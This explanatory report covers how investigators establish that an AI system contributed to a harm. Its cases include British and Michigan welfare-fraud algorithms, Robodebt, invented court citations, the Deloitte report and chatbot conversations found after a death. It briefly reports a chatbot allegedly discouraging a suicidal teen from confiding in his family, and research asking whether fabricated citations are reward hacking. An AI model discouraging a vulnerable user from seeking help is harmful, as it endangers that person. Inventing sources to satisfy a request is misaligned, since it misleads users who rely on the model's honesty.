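# Attributing real-world harms to AI systems when their use is invisible

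## What it means to attribute a harm to an AI system

Attributing a harm to an AI system means establishing, with stated evidence, that an AI system played a part in the events that led to the harm, which system it was, and what it contributed. Attribution is needed because companies, public agencies and criminals now use AI in ways that the people affected often cannot see. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, 2025). Each was recorded because somebody noticed or suspected that AI was involved.

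Often nobody is in a position to notice that an AI system contributed to a harm. In 2023 a charity wrote to Kate Osamor, the Member of Parliament for Edmonton in London, about a constituent whose Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had suspended. According to The Guardian's *UK risks scandal over ‘bias’ in AI tools* (2023), the woman had tried for well over a year to find out why. She had been unable to pay rent for 18 months and faced eviction. Nobody gave her a reason, so she could not know whether an official or a program had picked out her claim.

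In a parliamentary debate in January 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022), Osamor had already described 29 constituents, all Bulgarian nationals, whose payments the department had stopped in almost identical circumstances, in one case for 11 months. Her office learned little beyond the fact that a "risk review team" had the cases. The minister, David Rutley, replied that the team acted on intelligence about fraud, that nationality played no part, and that he could not say much about its methods without helping fraudsters. Claimants had no right to appeal a suspension. Osamor came to believe that an algorithm had flagged these claims. She may well be right, but none of the published accounts links a particular program to any of the 29 cases.

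### Four questions that need different evidence

When people argue about whether to attribute a harm to an AI system, they tend to conflate four questions: whether anyone used AI, which system it was and whose, whether it changed the outcome, and who is responsible for the harm.

Records of use, such as a contract, a log (a stored, time-stamped record of what a system did) or an official's testimony, establish whether anyone used AI. To attribute a particular harm to AI, the records must cover that specific case. For example, the risk review team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions began work in May 2020, but the Guardian dates the department's use of AI against benefit fraud to 2021. An early suspension of benefits may therefore have had nothing to do with AI.

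To identify the system involved in a harm, an investigator needs to know its name, its version, and the organisations behind it. Hoffmann, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, gives the example of an insurer that offers its customers a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the provider, the company that develops the model, and the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on others. A fault in the model could affect every firm that builds on it, while a fault in the insurer's set-up affects only the insurer's customers. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which model is used in a system involved in a harm.

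Whether the system changed the outcome depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) call something an AI harm only if it would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently, though the AI need not be the sole cause. They contrast two accidents. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to engage the brakes after a maintenance check, and the train's AI had no part in that. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its AI model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

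In the benefits cases, the answer depends on what happened between the flag and the suspension. Rutley said in June 2022, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2022), that when a computer highlights a risk, an official "intervenes and reviews the claim". But Big Issue reported in January 2024 that the department had until then suspended payments automatically when its software flagged an account, and that a senior official had told MPs of a change. If suspension was automatic, the flag alone stopped the payments. Even if an official reviewed the claim first, the flag may still have been decisive, because the official might never have opened the file without it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a risk model, raises the same difficulty.

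Responsibility for a harm depends on people's duties, and the evidence for it is what they knew and what they had undertaken to do. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, whose software nH Predict allegedly led it to deny care that physicians had approved. The families allege that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. The allegation concerns what the company owed its patients and the defence concerns whether the software changed any decisions, so a court could accept either without settling the other.

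### Why the use of AI can be invisible

Deployers often do not disclose that they use an AI system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refused to give the Guardian details of its algorithm in case they helped people to game the system. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, believes the department's annual accounts, in July 2022, were the first confirmation that it used machine learning in its fraud work. The charity's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* appeared about six months after Osamor questioned the minister.

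AI output can also pass for human work. Hoffmann and Frase mention a British firm that lost several hundred thousand dollars in 2019 to a single scam that used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Such a scam works only as long as the victim believes the imitation is real.

Systems that select or advise are harder to see than systems that decide, because a person signs the result. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" leaves room for a model that picks claims for a routine check, after which an official makes the referral. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which a model picks claims for review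 and staff make all the decisions. Both statements can be true, and a claimant under review could not learn from either whether a model had picked their claim.

Sometimes the records do not exist. The DWP says it cannot report the nationality of the people whose payments it suspended, so outsiders cannot test Osamor's suspicion against the national figures. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no record of its use.

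Some deployers have reason to hide what a system does. Hoffmann cites accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search rankings to favour their own brands. A rival seller would see only a drop in sales.

### Missed and false attribution

These conditions produce two kinds of error: missed attributions, where AI contributed to a harm but nobody established that it did, and false attributions, where AI contributed nothing or less than claimed.

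When nobody attributes a harm to the faulty system that caused it, the system keeps running, and each person it harms sees a private misfortune. *Risky business*, written by Stevens for the Child Poverty Action Group, reports that the DWP had suspended 174,000 claims under its risk review process by February 2022 and had lifted 5,346 of those suspensions. It is unknown how many of the rest were mistakes. Rutley told MPs that about 65% of those suspended never got in touch. They may have been fraudsters abandoning false claims, or people who did not understand what the department wanted from them.

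A false attribution leads people to fix the wrong thing. If investigators in Delhi had blamed the train's software, engineers would have rewritten it while staff kept leaving the brakes off. A false attribution can also shield the people who made the real decision from blame. Requiring stronger proof reduces false attributions but increases missed ones, and the balance between these errors depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined cases in which AI was involved.

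### Blaming the machine

Researchers long treated blame directed at a computer as scapegoating, a way for designers and managers to escape scrutiny. Killoran and Park trace this view to an era of rule-based software, when an investigator could find the bug and the person who had written it. They agree that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, but argue that blame directed at one still carries information about what failed. In their account, complaints that nobody understands the system indicate a lack of transparency, complaints that it overruled people indicate a loss of human control, and complaints that it behaved unethically indicate that somebody crossed a moral line. Their opinion article does not test whether such complaints lead investigators to the right fault. The scheme also can work only if people know that a system exists. Osamor's constituents did not know, so they could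 blame only the department.

One study gives the scapegoat view some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories of accidental harm involving generative AI, and to divide the fault in percentages among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, and then gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned.

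In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user picked up some of its share. That figure is measured against a baseline in which the deployer absorbs the AI's whole share, which the researchers do not commit to. If the baseline is instead a proportional increase for all three remaining parties, the shift remains in 26 of 95. The smaller figure is safer to use, and it still matters for compensation because, under the American rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault recovers nothing.

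Popular judgement is also a poor guide to whether the AI changed the outcome. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user and an AI system that together caused thefts from bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, participants rated the AI as the greater cause (80 out of 100, against 42 for the user). When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user as the greater cause (82, against 62 for the AI). Yet in that version they saw no significant difference between how likely the loss would have been without the user and how likely it would have been without the AI. Their ratings of cause followed who had been free to choose, which is more relevant to who should be held responsible than to whose involvement changed the outcome. The participants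 also knew exactly what each party had done, which real investigators seldom do.

### What counts as AI

Hoffmann and Frase found no universally accepted definition of AI and left the choice of definition to their framework's users. Systems that might count as AI range from simple to complex. A fixed rule written by a person might flag any claim whose address differs from the one in another database. A risk-scoring model learns which features went with fraud or error in past cases and uses them to rank new ones. A language model produces text in response to a request. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands or using other software.

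The DWP's fraud unit had more than 600 data-matching rules by March 2022, according to Stevens, and the department was trialling a learned model at about the same time. If a rule flagged the Edmonton claims, a strict definition of AI that covers only learned models removes all 29 from the count of AI harms, though the families' hardship is the same. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports on an official audit of a larger case, an anti-fraud scheme that stripped 23,000 British families of child benefit because data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. The tax authority, short of experienced staff, had also dropped a check against payroll records. These families could be counted only if the tally included automated data checks as well as learned models.

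Such choices help explain why two public incident databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both show a steep rise in harms but differ substantially in their totals. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the gap to differences in definitions and collection methods, and an incident must also pass several filters before anyone counts it. The wide definition is more practical for an investigator, provided the finding names the kind of system, because outsiders don't know at first whether a rule or a model produced a decision. The kind of system also determines which evidence to request: the text of a rule, the version and inputs of a risk model, the requests and replies of a language model, or the log of an agent's commands.

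### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence is a direct record, made by someone with first-hand knowledge or by the system as it ran. The DWP's accounts are a direct record that the department was trialling machine learning, but they don't show what happened to any individual claim.

A weaker form of attribution infers AI involvement from the traces an event leaves, and its strength depends on what else could have left the same traces. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI had enabled a cyberattack on the DWP's benefits systems. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) reports that he cited "the speed and nature of the activity" as his reason. Ordinary attack scripts are also fast, so his claim depends on the activity's "nature", which he did not describe. Investigators may have logs that show whether AI was used, but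 the public has only the inference.

Bare suspicion is a belief that AI was involved, with no record or distinctive trace to support it. It is a good reason to ask for records but a poor basis for a finding. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, had only suspicion when it wrote in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* that it knew of concerns about the Department for Work and Pensions' use of AI and was seeking assurance.

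One case can include all three grades. For the Edmonton suspensions, there is a direct record that the department used software to look for fraud. The run of Bulgarian nationals is a trace, but a learned model, a hand-written rule or a tip about an organised gang could each have produced it. It remains a suspicion that the woman facing eviction lost her income because of a flag from an AI system, and only the file on her claim could confirm this or rule it out.

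## First signs that an AI system was involved

An investigator usually starts with no record of AI use, only something odd, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, a stray tag in the text, a decision made in one second, or a chat history on a dead person's phone. Each of these can have another explanation.

### Invented citations

A language model writes by predicting plausible text, and a plausible reference looks the same whether or not the work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, with and without a request for sources. The request raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in their raw versions. Post-training is the stage at which developers tune a raw model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. People who ask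 a chatbot for references are therefore especially likely to get false ones, at least from models of this kind. Naboulsi leaves open whether the tuning rewards fake sources or only makes models obey the request.

The best-known collection of such errors comes from court cases. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of them in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that he normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

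It is usually clearer that a citation is fake than that AI was used. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 New York cases in one year where judges dealt with false citations or quotes. Not all the people who had filed without a lawyer admitted to using AI. A British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

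Some people who cite an invented case may not realise that they used AI. A senior British prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, relied on a non-existent precedent in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

People also garble references without using AI, and the software that checks references can garble them too. In January 2026 Kemal İlter, who works on information systems at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as a sign of AI invention. After a reader's question, he checked again and retracted the result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), because his program had misread the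 PDF files, running identifiers into the text next to them. He could trace 731 of the 939 flagged citations to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was invented. A new audit of the source files found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had failed to extract any citations, so the first audit had made hundreds of false attributions and missed most of the real cases.

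Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate the total number of hallucinated references rather than judging each one. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers against the main indexes. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, at a fairly steady rate, so the researchers counted only the excess over that baseline. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 in the four collections they studied. This is good evidence that AI put false references into the literature, but any particular unmatched reference may still be an ordinary mistake.

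To find invented references in a single document, somebody has to read the entries. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, could confirm only 30 of 464 suspect references as invented. One had a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong and no paper started on the page given. İlter found similar hybrids, two of which carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so an automatic lookup would have confirmed them. A careless human might get a year or an initial wrong, but is much less likely to supply a whole set of false co-authors. A reference's date is a weaker clue. When *GhostCite* (2026) had models generate citations, the invented share rose from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025.

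### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated welfare system. Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He knew the field well enough to recognise that they had not written them. Correspondence released by the employment department, DEWR, shows that the matter reached the department as a media enquiry, and that a deputy secretary then asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

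At that point the false references were only indirect evidence of AI use, since a dishonest author or badly garbled notes could also have produced them. Rudge himself spoke of a "strong hypothesis". Deloitte then issued a corrected version. In its methodology section, as quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the firm now disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for "traceability and documentation gaps". Rudge called the disclosure a confession.

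Deloitte confirmed in the disclosure that it had used AI and named the model, but did not say which passages or references the model produced. Accounting Times went further than the disclosure when it wrote that Deloitte had admitted to using AI "to write a report". Given the kind of errors, Rudge was very probably right to conclude that the model invented the references, but proving it would require logs of what staff asked and what the model returned. The department may have been able to look for such logs itself, because it licensed the tools, which ran on its own cloud account.

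Officials told a Senate hearing that the government had discovered the errors through the media and that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract (about 22%), according to an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was more than A$97,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October.

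### Leftover machine text

Chatbots surround their answers with text meant only for the user or the software that displays them, and people sometimes paste this text along with the answer. Authors on arXiv face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check machine-written material, writes Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library. Examples of such evidence include comments by the AI left in the manuscript and placeholder data that nobody replaced.

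The best-known trace of AI use appeared in the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a US government commission published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the report did not exist. The Washington Post then noticed that some web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to its sources. The White House press secretary described the problems as "formatting issues", and the health department corrected the references while standing by the report's substance.

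Such a tag is stronger evidence than an invented study, since no one would type it by hand and it points to a provider. Still, a staff member who used ChatGPT only to find a real paper and copy its address would leave the same tag, as would someone who copied the reference from another person's AI-assisted draft. The tag shows that a link passed through OpenAI's software at some point, but not who wrote the report's arguments. The absence of a tag proves even less, because anyone who knows about these tags can delete them in seconds.

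### Decisions too fast for a person

When a decision comes without any text, its timing may be the only clue. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match the treatments Cigna would pay for, and doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches.

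Cigna said the press had misrepresented the system. It said that PxDx uses no AI, only a simple sorting technology that matches codes and speeds up payment to doctors, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment.

Doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim can't have read the patients' files. That speed doesn't show whether the software was a learned model or a fixed list of codes, because both would be equally quick. If Cigna's description is accurate, PxDx counts as AI only under the wide definition that includes hand-written rules. Batch approval would also produce very short times if a human clerk had sorted the claims beforehand. The timing is better evidence about the doctors than about the software, since it shows that the human check Cigna's process relied on was close to nominal. A deployer can also easily hide this sign by holding each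 decision for a few minutes before a doctor releases it.

### Conversations found after a death

A private conversation with a chatbot stays hidden unless someone opens the device or the account. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation, expecting it to be in his social media or search history, and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They sued OpenAI in August, alleging among other things that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family.

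In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The company did not dispute that the conversations took place. A chat history is a direct record of use, so the doubt is about what the conversations contributed to the harm. A person may confide in a chatbot because they are already in despair, in which case the same messages would be on the phone even if the chatbot had made no difference. So many people now use chatbots that finding one on a phone means little until someone has read its replies.

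The AI company sometimes sees signs before relatives do. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations about gun violence by a user later identified as the suspect. The company reviewed the conversations and banned the account, but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. OpenAI reportedly contacted the police after the attack, according to the entry in the AI Incident Database's *large language model developers* listing. Adam Raine's family could find his conversations because they had his phone and he had not deleted them. If they had not had the phone, or if he had deleted the conversations, his death would probably have been recorded with no mention of AI.

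### Whether invented citations are becoming rarer

The court figures were still rising in early 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", and in April Charlotin told OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that the rate was still increasing. By November his quarterly count was falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

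Some of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in the whole database in the last days of 2025. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. Similar growth in the third quarter's figure would eliminate its fall from the first quarter's.

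The use of AI in court has almost certainly grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. That estimate comes from a detector, a program that judges from the text alone and is sensitive to its settings. *Pro Se Automation* provides rougher evidence, finding that the share of US federal civil cases filed without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If more filers use AI but the number of fake citations reaching judges stays constant, the rate per use has fallen.

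Scientific papers show the opposite trend. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that rate for the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These figures are per paper or per conference, not per use of AI, so they would rise with the number of authors using AI even if each use had become safer. Papers published in early 2026 also reflect the previous year's models.

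Tests suggest that how often a model invents citations depends largely on whether it can search. In a test of 100 references, Tay found that tools almost never invent a citation if they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Without a search tool, newer models can produce more fake references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the later ones cite far more, so users see more fake references per answer even where the share of fakes has not risen. Its tentative explanation is that developers now train models with search tools, and the models keep citing when the tool is missing. As of 2026, invented citations have most likely become rarer per use among people with good search-based tools, but not among those who use a model without search.

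### Use that leaves no sign

Even visible errors, such as citations of works that don't exist, mostly get through screening. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3% of those in a set of biology preprints remained in the journal version. According to *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has at least two references that are probably invented. All of those papers had passed peer review.

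The users these errors expose are also atypical. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose arXiv papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% less before 2023 than comparable researchers, and that solo authors and small teams had higher rates of such references than large teams. An experienced team that used the same model but checked its output would not appear in a count of these errors.

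Better models and half-hearted corrections both replace obvious errors with subtler ones. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted in January 2026 that they had revised a brief with generative AI without verifying the citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks around the invented quotes but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). A reader who looked up the cases in that version would find that they exist. The reader would have to study the decisions to discover a misreading of the kind lawyers also make without AI.

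Invented citations can become less common even as AI involvement rises, as seems to have happened in American courts during 2026. When a system only selects or ranks people, as one may have done with the Edmonton claimants, those people may see no text or timing that could reveal its use.

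## Finding out whether a public agency used an algorithm

When an agency uses a program only to select people for checks, the evidence of its use stays inside the agency. Outsiders can establish that a system exists with simple methods, such as searching a public register, but getting access to one person's file usually takes a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

### Public registers

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms their agencies use. In the Netherlands, each agency describes its own systems under set headings. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Overview of the status of those affected* describes a program that helps staff handle nearly 70,000 applications for redress after the childcare benefits scandal. It lists the data the program uses, its legal basis and the points at which staff check the results. It gives a start date of December 2021, which rules the program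 out as a cause of earlier harm. The entry mentions an assessment against non-discrimination principles but gives no results, and three of the five similar entries listed beside it leave the impact assessment field blank.

Agencies cannot register tools they do not know they have. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) asked 86 Dutch public bodies whether they used automated tools to select people or cases by risk. Of the 50 that answered, 11 said yes, 34 said no and 5 did not know. The researchers call these figures indicative because so many bodies did not reply. They also interviewed staff at 11 bodies, many of which were still drawing up an inventory. Most described their tools as "simple" decision trees rather than AI, so a register limited to AI would omit those tools.

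Britain announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records of their algorithms. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported a year later that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. The US federal inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in its 2024 edition, but it does not cover the systems that states use to run unemployment insurance. A missing entry in either register is therefore weak evidence that an agency uses no algorithm.

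### Information requests

Freedom of information laws let people ask an agency for documents. Requests work better when they name specific documents, such as the list of inputs, the supplier's contract or the results of internal tests. The Public Law Project obtained the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness test of a model that screens requests for advances on Universal Credit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the model had wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department would not say which groups fared worse, in case fraudsters used the answer. The test makes Osamor's suspicion about her Bulgarian constituents more plausible, but it covered only advances, and her constituents had lost payments they were already receiving.

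If one office refuses, another may hold the same information. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not release details of a model that selected parents for fraud checks, so journalists obtained data on its results from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. They reported in November 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds more often than others.

Agencies may also release only part of what people ask for. The French family benefits fund withheld its current scoring code but gave two older versions to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, which published them in 2023. Denmark's benefits authority, which uses up to 60 models, gave Amnesty International redacted documents and refused full access to code and data. An old version or a redacted document can prove that an agency used a model in a given period, but not that the model selected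 a particular claimant.

### A person's right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this requires in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the credit-scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what she may see.

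Agencies can avoid this duty by arguing that a person made the decision. The Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that risk selection needs no special law if consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. Drouen and colleagues describe the legal scholar Çapkurt's objection that the selection may itself be an automated decision if officials investigate only the people an algorithm picks. Çapkurt's reading better fits how selection works in practice, because people who aren't selected aren't investigated.

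Claimants also have to know that an agency may have used an algorithm before they can ask about it, and the Dutch bodies seldom tell them. One body hides the algorithm's score from its advisers, and does not tell them which clients it added to the list at random, so that they treat everyone alike. This is a sensible precaution against prejudice, but when a client asks, even an honest adviser may not know whether an algorithm was involved.

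Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask a deployer what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the final decision. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are on the high-risk list, but fixed rules written entirely by people do not count as AI under the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on that definition, so a delay could leave claimants unable to use the right until those rules apply.

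### Data protection authorities and auditors

Official bodies can demand documents that an agency would refuse to give a journalist. Rotterdam's Court of Audit examined the inputs of the city's welfare fraud model and warned that one of them, fluency in Dutch, could lead to discrimination. An investigator who finds such an audit learns that the model exists and what to request next.

Oversight bodies depend on the agency's cooperation. In the Robodebt scandal, the Australian government pursued welfare recipients for debts many did not owe. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a legal duty on department heads to assist the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It also recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with departments under investigation.

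### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for fraud and in many cases issued findings and penalties without human review. Steve Gray, who ran a free legal clinic for unemployed people, noticed a sharp rise in fraud cases around the time the system arrived. He told Michigan Public (2015) that he and his colleagues called it "robo-fraud".

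A lawyer worked out one of the errors from a single client's case. The client, called Sue in Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed*, had started a job on February 14, 2014. The system spread her January-to-March pay evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks, so she appeared to have earned wages in January while claiming benefits. The state demanded more than $11,000. Equal weekly earnings in a fraud notice are a useful sign of this method, and claimants can check them against their payslips.

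Gray and a fellow professor wrote to the US Department of Labor in 2015 about the unusual rate of accusations. BridgeDetroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now he's struggling to fix it* reports that their letter triggered federal and state reviews. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, and that many people had never received notice of the accusation. People who appealed may have had stronger cases than the rest.

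The agency stopped issuing computer-only findings in August 2015 and reviewed the old ones. The final count is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of the cases reviewed.

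The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed a little over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives the 93% alongside about 40,000 people wrongly accused. But 40,000 was the state's estimate, at the time, of everyone accused, including those whose findings it later upheld. The final review put the number of people involved at 49,910. 85% is the better figure for computer-only findings because it covers nearly twice as many cases.

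The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In an earlier batch of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. The review is strong evidence that the state had accused people of fraud without proof, but it is less reliable for estimating how many had been paid correctly.

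Michigan and its suppliers had refused to disclose the logic of the state's unemployment system, but lawsuits revealed some of it. Court records and testimony to legislators showed that claimants who made a mistake could be accused of fraud for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

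The main damages case shows how long an agency can resist a claim. Grant Bauserman sued in September 2015, after the agency claimed he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund. The agency soon declared its findings against him "null and void" and returned the money, but it fought the lawsuit for years, arguing that the claims were late and that the state could not be made to pay damages. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

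A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, because the law set a six-month limit for such claims. About 8,100 people were on the list of those eligible, according to a press report held by the AI Incident Database. That list understates the number of people harmed because it leaves out most of those whose findings the state reversed.

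### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made an error much like Michigan's, over a longer period. It took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The average is A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those when they correctly reported earning nothing. The scheme treated the benefits paid in those fortnights as a possible debt, which the person had to disprove.

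Under the Robodebt scheme, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In July 2023 the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's findings, says the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

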